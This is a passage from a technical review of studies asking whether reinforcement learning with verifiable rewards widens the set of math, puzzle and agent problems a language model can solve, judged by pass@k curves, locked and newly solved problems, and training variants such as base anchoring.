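At k = 128, Skywork's pass@k is within a tenth of a point of its base model's, but 43 problems were solved by only one of the two models. *The Invisible Leash* gives a smaller example from a set of 50 language problems, where each model solved 12 but only 10 were solved by both.

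The counts depend heavily on n, the number of attempts per problem. Skywork had 21 newly solved problems in one study at n = 128, but only two in another that gave the models thousands of attempts. The studies used different problem sets, which may explain part of the difference. But the base model also had many more chances in the second study, so many of the gains at n = 128 are probably problems that it could already solve and that training only made easier.

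Luck also moves problems between the categories. A model that solves a problem in 1 of 128 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all 128. In Yang's test, the base model solved 27 problems exactly once and 22 exactly twice. If training had changed nothing, roughly 13 of these would still have looked locked, and about as many other problems would have looked newly solved. DeepScaleR's 12 newly solved problems are no more than chance would produce, but its 33 locked problems are well above that. Running both models again on the problems that changed category would separate lasting changes from luck.

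*The Invisible Leash* looked for lasting changes in another way, by measuring each model's perplexity on reasoning written by stronger models. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability. On the AIME24 problems that only the base model solved, the perplexity of Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning was 1.70 for the base model and 2.12 for ProRL. On the OlympiadBench problems that only ProRL solved, it was 1.65 for the base model and 1.38 for ProRL. Both changes are in the expected direction, but perplexity also rose from 8.76 to 14.91 on AIME24 problems that neither model solved, so a rise isn't specific to lost problems.

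The balance between gained and lost problems can shift during a single training run. *The Invisible Leash* followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through training with DAPO. Between step 30 and step 300, the number of newly solved OlympiadBench problems fell from 13 to 5, while the number of lost problems rose from 22 to 61.

### Solutions too rare to reward

Zhou sorted problems by the base model's success rate before checking how training changed the results. Easy problems have a success rate above 60%, and reachable ones lie between 10% and 60%. Boundary problems have a success rate below 10% but a pass@256 above 40%, which corresponds to a success rate of about 0.2% or more. Problems below that threshold are out of reach. Zhou used a separate set of base model attempts to assign the categories, so the same lucky success couldn't both make a problem a boundary problem and count towards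 the base model's score on it.

GRPO seldom samples a correct solution to reward on boundary problems. If a correct solution has probability 0.01, a group of eight attempts misses it about 92% of the time. A group with no correct solution doesn't reinforce the wrong answers either, but updates from other problems can make those answers more likely. The correct solution may then become even rarer before any group contains it.

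Zhou simplifies this into a model in which training makes the correct answer certain above a threshold and eliminates it below. Since losing a rarely solved problem hardly affects pass@1, a test set with enough such problems would show a gain at k = 1 and a loss at k = 256.

To test the idea, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH with and without a safeguard called base anchoring. For each training problem, the method draws eight attempts from the base model. If all eight fail, it replaces the GRPO update with a penalty for moving away from the base model's token probabilities. Otherwise, GRPO proceeds as usual. The method protected about 70% of the training problems and added about 1% to the number of attempts. The table gives averages on the Omni-MATH test problems over three training runs with base anchoring and three without.

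| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 39.2% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 49.6% | 60.8% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with base anchoring | 29.0% | 58.0% | 67.9% | 73.0% |

Anchoring raised the whole pass@k curve. At k = 256, it scored 4.7 points higher than plain GRPO, and the gap was nearly the same in all three pairs of runs. On 3,000 problems kept out of training, plain GRPO lowered pass@256 on the boundary problems by 39 points, while with anchoring it rose by 1.7 points (95% interval −2.1 to +5.5).

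The counts of lost problems are harder to interpret. Plain GRPO lost 654 boundary problems on average and the anchored version lost 91, but the paper gives totals over all categories of only 201 and 73. These figures can't all be right if they count the same thing, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The benchmark curves are safer evidence because they don't depend on these counts.

Zhou also tried simpler alternatives, with one run of each.

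| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Change in pass@256 on boundary problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 25.0% | 68.4% | −39 points |
| KL penalty on every problem | 23.8% | 70.3% | −18 |
| Bonus for entropy | 22.9% | 70.8% | −13 |
| Anchoring a random 70% of problems | 22.4% | 69.7% | −24 |
| Stopping after 300 of 1,000 steps | 25.0% | 70.2% | −16 |
| Leaving out the risky problems | 26.7% | 70.5% | −12 |
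| Base anchoring | 28.8% | 73.2% | +2 |

Anchoring did best on every measure, and choosing problems at random worked much worse than choosing those the base model had failed. Leaving the risky problems out of training also removed most of the boundary loss. If updates from easier problems were the main cause of that loss, leaving out the hard ones should have helped less. This suggests that training on the hard problems did much of the damage, but the evidence is weak because each alternative was run only once.

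### Equal problems with different outcomes

Yang found that two problems equally hard for the base model can have opposite outcomes after training, which a threshold on the base model's success rate can't explain. The base model solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

Luck can't explain so large a difference. When Yang split ProRL's attempts into two halves of 64, it had solved the first problem 53 times in one half and 52 in the other, and the second problem in neither. For every problem in the test, he then measured how far ProRL's success rate in each half was from the typical rate for problems of equal base difficulty. The deviations in the two halves had a correlation of 0.89, whereas they would have been mostly noise and would not have agreed if base difficulty determined the outcome. Similar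 tests led to the same conclusion for all 20 sets of results he analysed, including programming problems and models fine-tuned on worked solutions.

Yang derives one possible reason from an idealized version of RLVR, in which training raises the base model's probability of each response to some power, multiplies the results for correct responses by a constant, and rescales everything to add up to 1. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 10% of the time. On problem A, the other 90% of attempts all give the same wrong answer. On problem B, they are spread evenly over 90 wrong answers. If each answer is treated as a single response, the power is 2, and the constant is 5, training lowers the success rate on A to 6% and raises it on B to 85%. The base model's pass@k is the same on both problems because it depends only on the success rate, but a tally of the wrong answers would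 show the difference before training.

When Yang fitted a model that allowed for such differences, the average success rate rose at nearly every level of difficulty, but the hardest problems were split between gains and losses. The table groups problems by how often the base model solved them in 128 attempts. Problems not listed in either column kept about the same success rate or got worse without reaching zero.

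| Base successes | Problems | DeepScaleR: improved | DeepScaleR: locked | ProRL: improved | ProRL: locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 41% | 59% | 41% | 44% |
| 2 | 22 | 32% | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| 3–4 | 20 | 60% | 20% | 55% | 30% |
| 5–8 | 26 | 50% | 19% | 62% | 12% |

Fewer than half of the hardest problems, those in the first two rows, improved after training. Among problems that the base model solved once and that did not lock, the median success rate rose sevenfold. This figure overstates the improvement because a problem that starts with one success can only decline by locking, and the median excludes locked problems.

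### What happens on locked problems

About 3% of the 1,060 problems locked under each of the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, and about 2% locked in Yang's other comparisons where the curves visibly crossed. He first checked whether the trained models had failed only because they ran out of tokens or wrote answers that the verifier couldn't read. DeepScaleR made 4,224 attempts at its 33 locked problems. Over 99% of the attempts ended with a properly marked answer, and a more lenient check found no correct answers that the verifier had missed.

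The attempts tended to agree on a wrong answer. On the median locked problem, the most common wrong answer accounted for 51% of attempts, compared with 32% on hard problems that had not locked. In 14 of the 29 cases where the base model's most common answer was also wrong, DeepScaleR settled on that same answer. For ProRL at 16k tokens, the most common wrong answer accounted for 88% of attempts on average. DeepScaleR still gave a median of 12 different answers in 128 attempts on its locked problems, so it often strongly preferred one answer without always repeating it.

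One geometry problem is to find the volume left in a unit cube after removing every point within a taxicab distance of 3/5 from any corner. Subtracting eight corner pieces gives 89/125, but neighbouring pieces overlap slightly, so the correct answer is 179/250. The base model found it once in 128 attempts, while DeepScaleR gave 89/125 in 125 of 128. In one further attempt, DeepScaleR identified a point in its written reasoning that lay in two of the pieces, then concluded that the pieces didn't overlap.

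With extra attempts at 16k tokens, ProRL solved nine of its 22 locked problems, two of them only once. It failed all 4,352 attempts on each of the other 13, which puts its success rate on each below about 0.07% with 95% confidence. When Yang sampled new attempts from the base model, the model again produced complete correct solutions to nine of the persistent problems, so its original successes on those were not flukes.

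He then gave ProRL the beginning of the base model's correct solution to each of these nine problems and had it complete each solution 32 times.

| Tokens supplied | Correct continuations |
|---|---|
| 8, 32 or 128 | 0 of 288 at each length |
| 512 | 2 of 288 (0.7%) |
| 2,048 | 6 of 256 (2.3%) |
| 4,096 | 44 of 256 (17.2%) |

The median solution was 5,813 tokens long, so 4,096 tokens covered most of a typical one. Even then, ProRL never finished five of the problems correctly. The 17.2% success rate drops to about 5% without one problem, which accounted for 32 of the 44 successes.

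Yang concludes that the preference for the wrong answer affects the whole solution, not just its opening. The result is consistent with this, but the test lacks a baseline. Having the base model continue from the same starting points would show how hard these solutions are for any model to finish. The verifier also checked only the final answers, so some of the supplied reasoning may have been flawed.

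### GRPO and fine-tuning up to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in their training data, length of training and much else, but the five models Yang trained himself all started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. He trained four of them for 100 GRPO updates on a pool of 8,000 problems. Three of these used groups of 4, 8 and 16 attempts respectively, and the fourth used groups of 4 with a weaker KL penalty. The fifth model used supervised fine-tuning on the 1,405 problems in the pool that came with reference solutions. He tested all five on 3,000 problems that none had trained on.

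| Training | First k behind the base model | Lead at k = 4,096 | 95% band at k = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | −10 problems | −0.97 to +0.30 points |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | −17 | −1.22 to +0.09 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | −16 | −1.21 to +0.14 |
| GRPO, groups of 4, weaker KL penalty | 216 | −14 | −1.10 to +0.17 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Never | +24 | +0.23 to +1.37 |

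All four GRPO models fell behind the base model near k = 200 and stayed behind at every larger k. The losses were small, and at k = 4,096 every GRPO band included zero. The four models' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share a base model and a test set. The fine-tuned model's lead is better established, since its whole band stayed above zero at every k. At k = 1, however, it led the base model by only 12 points, compared with 23 for the GRPO model with groups of 8.

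The range of answers narrowed more under GRPO than under fine-tuning. In 256 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, the base model gave an average of 18.2 different answers per problem, the fine-tuned model gave 8.6, and the GRPO models gave 4.0 to 4.4. The most common answer's share of attempts was 51% for the base model, 69% for the fine-tuned model, and 83% to 85% for the GRPO models.

The base and fine-tuned models both solved seven problems that none of the four GRPO models solved. One was a probability question for which the correct method was Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often a random quantity is far from its average. The base model answered it correctly once in 256 attempts and the fine-tuned model 39 times. Each GRPO model gave an answer based on the normal distribution more than 80% of the time. Since all four separate GRPO runs failed on the same problems, chance differences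 between runs can't be the whole explanation.

*The Invisible Leash* found a similar contrast with a larger base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a different training set. In 256 attempts at each OlympiadBench problem, the fine-tuned version solved 49 problems that the base model had not and lost 25 that it had, while the version trained with DAPO gained 25 and lost 61.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the training method, because fine-tuning on supplied solutions also gives the model information that its own attempts may not contain. Rath and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own correct attempts, and it matched GRPO at k = 32 but did not beat it. Their test stopped well short of k = 200, so it doesn't show whether the advantage comes from fine-tuning itself or from the reference solutions.

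### Testing the two accounts

In his most striking demonstration, Yang deletes the locked problems and redraws the curves. DeepScaleR's deficit of 2.0 points at k = 128 becomes a lead of 1.2, and the curves no longer cross. This lead follows from arithmetic alone, since removing all the losses leaves 12 gains among the remaining 1,027 problems. The same would happen in any comparison, whatever had caused the losses.

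He therefore ran controls that removed an equal number of other problems. In one, he removed an unlocked problem of matching base difficulty in place of each locked one. The curves still crossed, but at k = 13 instead of k = 22. This control keeps all 33 losses and all 12 gains, so its result at k = 128 is also fixed by arithmetic, and only the curve below that point is informative. There, the matched control shows that removing hard problems in general doesn't eliminate the crossing, while the original deletion shows that declines on the other problems are too small to cause one. However, removing problems chosen for their bad results raises the curve for the remaining problems, even when some of those results were bad luck. Choosing the locked problems from half of the attempts and redrawing the curves from the other half would remove that bias.

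In a different calculation that deleted no problems, Yang used his fitted model to replace each problem's success rate after training with the average for problems of equal base difficulty. The crossing vanished for ProRL and moved from k = 23 to k = 51 for DeepScaleR. This supports the view that the loss comes largely from unequal outcomes among equally hard problems, although the result depends on how well the model fits.

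Zhou's account fits the group-size results less well. Yang's GRPO runs were short, so each training problem came up only once or twice. A solution with a 5% success rate would have appeared at least once in training for about 28% of such problems with groups of 4, 47% with groups of 8 and 71% with groups of 16. If missed solutions were the main cause of the losses, groups of 16 should have prevented many more of them. Yet the model trained with groups of 16 fell behind at about the same k as the others and ended with a similar deficit. The test isn't decisive, because a solution with a 1% success rate would usually have gone unseen even with groups of 16, and the bands are wide enough to hide a modest benefit.

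Long training poses a different problem for the account. Zhou's runs had 1,000 updates of 256 problems each. If the training set had 2,000 problems, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments on Omni-MATH, each problem would have received about 1,000 attempts. A solution whose probability stayed at 0.01 would then have turned up about ten times. For the account to hold, the drift would have to make that solution much rarer early in training.

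Both papers also measured their main losses on problems outside the training set. GRPO never sampled a group of solutions to those problems, so missing a correct solution to one of them can't have directly caused its loss. The loss must have come from training on other problems. Liu proves that losses require some link between problems in an idealized setting where training follows the exact gradient. If each problem had its own policy in that setting, no success rate would ever fall.

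In Liu's model, problems share solution strategies, and training favours the strategies that succeed most often on average. Suppose a model uses strategy A in 80% of attempts and strategies B and C in 10% each. Only B solves the first problem and only C solves the second, so both start with a success rate of 10%. Over the whole training set, A succeeds 50% of the time, B 60% and C 10%. If training multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(10 × its average success rate) and rescales, the first problem's success rate rises to 25% and the second's falls to 0.2%. Problems with the same initial success rate can therefore diverge, as Yang observed, even without sampling error. This weakens Zhou's argument that the loss must come from small groups, though small groups could still increase the loss.

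The accounts are partly compatible. A dominant wrong answer could displace a rare solution more easily when training seldom rewards that solution, and base anchoring might help by keeping the wrong answer from becoming more dominant. Anchoring improved results in Zhou's experiments, but this doesn't show which mechanism matters more. A sharper test would record every group during training, then compare equally hard training problems for which a solution was or wasn't sampled. If the missed-solution account is right, problems with no rewarded attempt should lock onto a wrong answer much more often than the others, even when wrong answers were equally concentrated at the start.

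## Judging a claim that training has widened the search

Several groups argue that longer training, broader data or better-chosen problems can let a model solve problems that its base model couldn't. Their main evidence is usually that the trained model's pass@k stays above the base model's at large k. A short token limit, an unfamiliar answer format, a small test or too few attempts by the base model can produce the same gap, so the claim needs evidence beyond the curve.

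### A standard for the claim

A convincing claim of wider search would meet six conditions:

1. The trained model's lead persists or grows up to the largest k tested, and a paired test rules out chance there.
2. The test problems are new to both models, and nobody used them to choose the checkpoint or the training method.
3. Both models face the same verifier, with a prompt, temperature and token limit that don't handicap either of them.
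4. The base model gets enough attempts for its curve to have nearly levelled off, on problems that are hard to guess.
5. The researchers name the newly solved and the locked problems, and test them again with fresh attempts.
6. If the claim is about reinforcement learning, the training supplies rewards and no worked solutions.

The fourth condition is hard to meet on AIME, because uniform guessing would solve more than 99.9% of the problems at k = 8,192. Programming tasks and puzzles with long answers are better tests.

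Fresh attempts are needed because luck alone can make a problem look newly solved or locked. The last condition is needed because solutions written by a stronger model can raise coverage by themselves, as they did for DeepSeek's distilled model.

### Why "out of reach" needs a threshold

The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. A language model gives every finite text a probability above zero, so if its ability meant its support in this strict sense, training could never add or remove a solution.

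*The Invisible Leash* calls a problem accessible to a model if the model's success rate, under given sampling settings, is above some small number ε. Since the true success rate is unknown, the paper measures "empirical support", the set of problems that a model solves at least once in n attempts. This works like a success-rate threshold near 1/n, though not a sharp one.

Training can raise the probability of solving a problem above the threshold ε without producing any new kind of solution. The paper analyses an idealized form of training that multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor, which can be enough if success was previously very rare. A claim of wider search should therefore include the number of samples within which the base model failed.

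### ProRL and AceReason-Nemotron

The best-known argument for longer training comes from the developers of ProRL. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), they argued that earlier studies had stopped after a few hundred steps, too soon for new abilities to develop. They trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO with a KL penalty. To keep the model exploring, they periodically reset the reference model from which the penalty measures distance.

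*The Invisible Leash* tested ProRL and seven other trained models against their base models on mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual questions. The first six models in the table got 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 at each problem in the other subjects.

| Trained model | Problems | Newly solved | Locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 3,404 | 36 | 163 |
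| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 3,404 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 3,404 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3,404 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,950 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,950 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B (256 attempts) | 1,547 | 83 | 104 |
| Open Vision Reasoner 7B (8,192 attempts) | 1,304 | 3 | 4 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. For the last three, the difference is small enough to be due to chance, but for the others a sign test gives p-values of about 0.01 or less. These results are strong evidence against the claim that longer training widened ProRL's search overall, though some of the 36 or 48 newly solved problems may be real gains.

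The paper measures discovery as the share of a trained model's solved problems that are newly solved. This measure can exaggerate how much more training helps where the base model is weak, because a strong base model leaves few problems to discover. For the first version of ProRL, the share was eight times as high outside mathematics (2.9%) as in mathematics (0.4%), where the base model had already solved 91% of the problems. Of the problems the base model had failed, ProRL solved 31 of 705 outside mathematics (4.4%) and 5 of 136 in mathematics (3.7%). Without the factual questions of SimpleQA, which practice at reasoning would hardly help with, the figure outside mathematics rises to 28 of 373 (7.5%), about twice the rate in mathematics.

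Lucky guesses could account for some of the losses. At these budgets the AIME results are weak evidence about reasoning, but AIME contributes only seven of ProRL's 56 locked mathematics problems. Most of the others come from OlympiadBench and Minerva, whose answers are harder to guess at random. Luck may still explain a few of those, because the verifier checked only final answers.

The evidence that training had widened AceReason-Nemotron's search was stronger at smaller k. In Yang's test at 32k tokens, its estimated lead over its base model lasted to k = 128, and Wen and colleagues found it ahead on most versions of LiveCodeBench up to k = 1,024. With 2,048 attempts, *The Invisible Leash* found the 7-billion-parameter model about level with its base model on LiveCodeBench. Of 454 problems, six were solved only by the trained model and eight only by the base model. Since unit tests make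 it unlikely that a guess will pass, the most natural reading is that training made correct programs easier to find and left coverage about the same.

Higher token entropy doesn't show that training widened ProRL's search either. The model's average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52 during training, but the entropy of its final answers over 32 attempts per problem fell from 1.30 to 0.66. That drop is equivalent to going from 3.7 equally common answers to 1.9.

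### Puzzles that the base model almost never solves

Synthetic puzzles allow a more direct test of discovery. A program can generate as many new ones as needed, and researchers can make them harder until the base model's success rate is close to zero. *The Invisible Leash* tested ProRL on such puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated tasks. The table of gains and losses above excludes these results, which include the tasks on which ProRL improved most.

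ProRL had been trained on Reasoning Gym data and had learned the expected answer formats. The base model had not, so the researchers clarified the prompts and made the parser more lenient. For example, the parser accepted fractions written in LaTeX and palindromes with spaces between the letters. Without these changes, part of ProRL's lead would have come from formatting.

Graph colouring shows what happens as a puzzle gets harder. The model must colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a colour.

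| Puzzle | Base, k = 1 | Base, k = 64 | Base, k = 1,024 | ProRL, k = 1 | ProRL, k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard size | 14% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 points | 10% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 points | 0% | 19% | 41% | 88% | 100% |

In the first two rows, training made the model reliable at something it could already do. In the third, ProRL leads by 59 percentage points after 1,024 attempts, and the paper counts this as an expansion. Yet the task is the same except for five more points. The base model's success rate has dropped below what 1,024 attempts can reliably detect, which is enough to make a gain in reliability look like a new ability.

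With 4,096 attempts, the base model reached 90% on the 20-point puzzles, so most of ProRL's lead disappeared. But the last points on its curve are questionable. If success rates are fixed, each doubling of k can raise pass@k by at most twice as much as the previous doubling did. Let x be the chance that k attempts at a puzzle all fail. Going from k to 2k adds x − x², and going from 2k to 4k adds x² − x⁴. The second gain is the first multiplied by x(1 + x), which is at most 2. The base model gained 4 percentage points between k = 512 and k = 1,024, so it should have gained at most 8 between k = 1,024 and k = 2,048, but it gained 36.

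Chance is unlikely to explain such a large jump, and a change in the runs or the scoring seems more plausible. Smaller jumps occur at k = 2,048 in ProRL's results on the other two tasks the paper lists as expansions. Until someone repeats the test with one fixed set-up, we can't tell from the results above k = 1,024 how much of ProRL's lead would last.

The strongest evidence for wider search comes from boxnet, a planning task whose answer is a structured list of moves. ProRL's lead over the base model was 7 points at k = 1 and stayed between 11 and 15 points at every k from 4 to 16,384. At k = 16,384, ProRL solved 49% and the base model 35%. This meets the first condition better than any other result for ProRL. But the curves don't show which puzzles were newly solved, and the paper suggests that the gain might come from more reliable formatting or better coordination of steps the base model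 could already do.

The base model also overtook ProRL on some puzzles. On power_function, which requires calculating powers, ProRL led by 62% to 47% with one attempt but stayed at 90% from k = 8 to k = 1,024, while the base model reached 100% by k = 32. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain this result, since the answers are long numbers. They are a more plausible explanation for the base model overtaking ProRL on family_relationships, because there are a limited number of words for relatives.

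### Guru and training on several domains

Most of the evidence against wider search comes from mathematics and programming, which base models are trained on heavily before reinforcement learning. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) also included subjects less common in that earlier training in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on Guru, their dataset of 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables.

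On AIME24, the trained 7-billion-parameter model's curve crossed its base model's at k = 64, while the trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every k tested. On Zebra Puzzle, which involves working out who lives where from a list of clues, both trained models stayed ahead. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training extended what the models could solve on this task.

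The Zebra Puzzle result is promising because the test puzzles were newly generated and a full solution is hard to guess. But Guru's training data also contained Zebra puzzles, so the answer format could matter again. The other RLVR models, which had not trained on these puzzles, scored at most about 1%, compared with 39% and 45% for the Guru models. Because the scoring gives partial credit, even random grid entries would earn some points, so scores this close to zero suggest that the verifier could not read many of the answers. If the base models had the same problem, some of Guru's lead at large k came from learning how to present an answer.

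The sampling settings are another reason for caution. Cheng and colleagues used a top-p of 0.7 in their standard evaluations, which is much stricter than the usual 0.95. They found that raising top-p or temperature increased the trained model's pass@k at large k. The base model would need the same adjustment before anyone could say that the larger models' AIME curves never cross.

During training, Cheng and colleagues also tracked the smaller model's results on AIME24, ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) and a task of predicting what a program does. Until about step 160, pass@1 rose while pass@k at the largest k fell sharply. After that, both rose slowly. Entropy dropped quickly until step 160 and then levelled off.

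This is evidence that a loss of coverage can partly reverse, but the finished model still scored below its base model on AIME24 beyond k = 64, so the result doesn't show a net gain on that benchmark.

### Does coverage shrink first and expand later?

Yao and colleagues propose that the two sides of the dispute have looked at different stages of training. In the first stage, training reinforces correct choices that the model already makes often. In the second, the probability of those choices has little room left to rise, and better but rarer choices can catch up.

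They derive this from the expected change in a token's logit, the number from which the model calculates the token's probability. For token v, their result simplifies to

expected change = η · π(v) · (A(v) − average A)

where η is the learning rate, π(v) is the token's probability and A(v) is its advantage, meaning how much better than average it does. The average weights each token by its probability. Because π(v) multiplies everything else, a rare token changes slowly even if it is very good.

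In one example, three choices have rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0, and starting probabilities of 50%, 1% and 49%. The average reward is 0.26, so the first choice's logit grows by 0.12η and the best choice's by only 0.0074η. Later, when the first choice has reached 98% and the other two have 1% each, the average reward is 0.5. The first choice's logit has then stopped growing, but the best choice's still gains 0.005η per update, so the best choice will eventually take over. The number of updates this takes is roughly inversely proportional to the best choice's probability.

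The example depends on the rare choice earning a higher reward than the common one. RLVR usually gives every correct answer a reward of 1. If the common and rare choices both earn 1, the rare one never becomes as likely as the common one, which has the same advantage and a higher probability. Yao and colleagues reply that other terms in the training formula can create differences between correct answers, but they don't show that these differences favour rare solutions. The argument is stronger for a step in the middle of a solution, where one option may lead to the right answer more often than another. That would explain why training eventually finds more reliable methods, but not how a model would learn to solve problems on which every sampled attempt fails.

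Measured runs don't all follow the same order either. Guru's coverage fell and then rose slowly. In Yue and colleagues' long run, pass@256 on Omni-MATH fell at each checkpoint, whereas *Ring-Zero* reported an early rise followed by a plateau. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that *The Invisible Leash* followed for 300 steps ended below its starting pass@256 on five of six tests. On two of those five, it had briefly been ahead by one problem. Some of these runs may have stopped before a second stage began, but unless the account predicts when that stage starts, any decline is consistent with it.

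Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and with a variant that learns only from attempts that score below average. Plain GRPO matched the base model's pass@256 on AIME25, at 46.7%, and the variant reached 66.7%, which is six more problems. Even if the variant solved every problem that plain GRPO solved, a sign test would give p = 0.03, and this was the largest gain among four methods and five tests. They reported pass@k only for finished models, so the experiment doesn't test whether coverage shrinks and then expands during training.

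### Choosing problems near the edge of reach

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) try to use the problems that give GRPO no direct signal because every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they sample 256 attempts per training problem to find problems the model rarely or never solves. A stronger model writes solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, the model being trained learns to imitate the solutions, and GRPO then trains it on problems of suitable difficulty.

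The table gives pass@256 before and after the whole procedure.

| Base model | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.7% → 60.0% | 53.3% → 63.3% | 95.4% → 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% → 52.2% | 26.7% → 45.6% | 94.1% → 95.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3% → 50.0% | 12.2% → 33.3% | 91.7% → 94.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.3% → 60.0% | 20.0% → 20.0% | 73.6% → 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 16.7% → 20.0% | 10.0% → 16.7% | 78.2% → 85.6% |

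The average gain is 9.8 points, compared with a loss of 0.5 points for plain RLVR. The two AIME tests make up two-thirds of this average, although they have only 30 problems each. If every problem counts equally, the gain is about 6 points, which is still large, and the direction is consistent across models. Cai and colleagues count 226 newly solved problems over the five models, and their totals imply 38 locked ones. These counts need checking, because the paper lists 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training, while the model's pass@256 scores imply 53.

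The base models' low scores are a bigger concern. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to judge other models' reasoning, solved none of the AIME24 problems and 15% of MATH500 with one attempt. In *The Invisible Leash*, an older DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 31% and 85% on the same tests with a 32k token limit. A short token limit would explain the low scores, since these models write long solutions. Training could then raise pass@256 by teaching a model to finish sooner.

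The plain RLVR models that Cai and colleagues trained were also weak. The one that started from Qwen2.5-7B reached 24% on MATH500, while Yue and colleagues' GRPO run from the same base model reached 74% after 150 steps. Beating the weaker model is therefore weak evidence of an improvement over standard RLVR.

Even with better baselines, the experiment wouldn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the training includes the teacher's solutions. A comparison with a model trained only on those solutions would show how much GRPO added. The result suggests that a few well-chosen solutions, followed by RLVR, may raise coverage.

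### Agents that search for information

An agent can use tools and act on the results before it answers, so one attempt may involve several steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, measure PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use a tool up to T times. With T = 0, it is ordinary pass@k. They define an agent's capability boundary as everything it could solve with unlimited attempts. That definition has the same defect as strict support, and they actually measure success within 64 attempts.

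They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions from HotPotQA, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning on worked examples. The agent could search ten paragraphs supplied with each question. The hardest of their three test categories has 100 "bridge" questions, where the agent has to find one fact before it can look for the answer. For example, to give the nationality of a film's director, it first has to find out who the director is. The table gives the results with up to five searches.

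| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 36.3% | 53.5% | 67.5% | 77.0% |
| GRPO | 33.5% | 54.1% | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 27.4% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 73.0% |

GRPO usually raises pass@1, and the base model catches up at larger k. Here the GRPO model is 2.8 points behind the base model at k = 1, matches it by k = 4 and leads by 4 points at k = 64. Its curve is steeper because its successes are spread over more questions. Its attempts are also slightly more varied, averaging 45.5 different search sequences in 64 attempts, compared with 40.1 for the base model.

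Zhai and colleagues interpret this as reliability traded for new capability. But GRPO rewards success in single attempts, and it didn't improve pass@1 on these questions. A small increase in randomness could lower pass@1 and raise pass@64 in the same way, even if the agent had learned nothing. They tested only one temperature. Running the base model at a slightly higher temperature would show whether added randomness is enough to close the gap.

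The 4-point lead could also be due to chance. The GRPO model solved five questions that the base model missed, and the base model solved one that the GRPO model missed. If each of these six questions were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. A checkpoint from 150 steps earlier led the base model by only one point. The evidence that GRPO beat fine-tuning is stronger, since the GRPO model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed, while the fine-tuned model solved only one that the GRPO model missed (p = 0.02). These results support GRPO over fine-tuning on 200 worked examples, but not the claim that GRPO widened the search beyond the base model's.

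The questions may not test the intended skill very well either. With one search per attempt, the base model solved 67% of the bridge questions within 64 attempts, and allowing a second search raised this only to 76%, although Zhai and colleagues argue that no number of attempts can make up for having only one search on such questions. With only ten paragraphs to choose from, an agent can sometimes find the second fact directly.

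They did inspect the five newly solved questions, which few other studies do. In each case, the base model had found the first fact but failed to use it properly in the next search. GRPO plausibly improved this step, and a larger test could easily check. If the true rates are 5% newly solved and 1% locked, about 300 of the thousands of bridge questions in HotPotQA would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

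## Training on pass@k and what it does to the measure

Ordinary RLVR rewards each attempt separately, so it trains for pass@1, and pass@k at large k often falls. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO. Pass@1 on the programming problems of CodeContests rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. Several groups have tried to prevent this loss by using pass@k itself as the reward, and this usually raises pass@k in their experiments, which are mostly on open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. But a model can also raise its pass@k by spreading its guesses over more answers, so a steep curve is weaker evidence of wider search if the model was trained on pass@k.

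### The gradient of pass@k

Training moves a model's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, which is the gradient (written ∇). For one problem with success rate p, the chain rule gives

∇[1 − (1 − p)^k] = k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p

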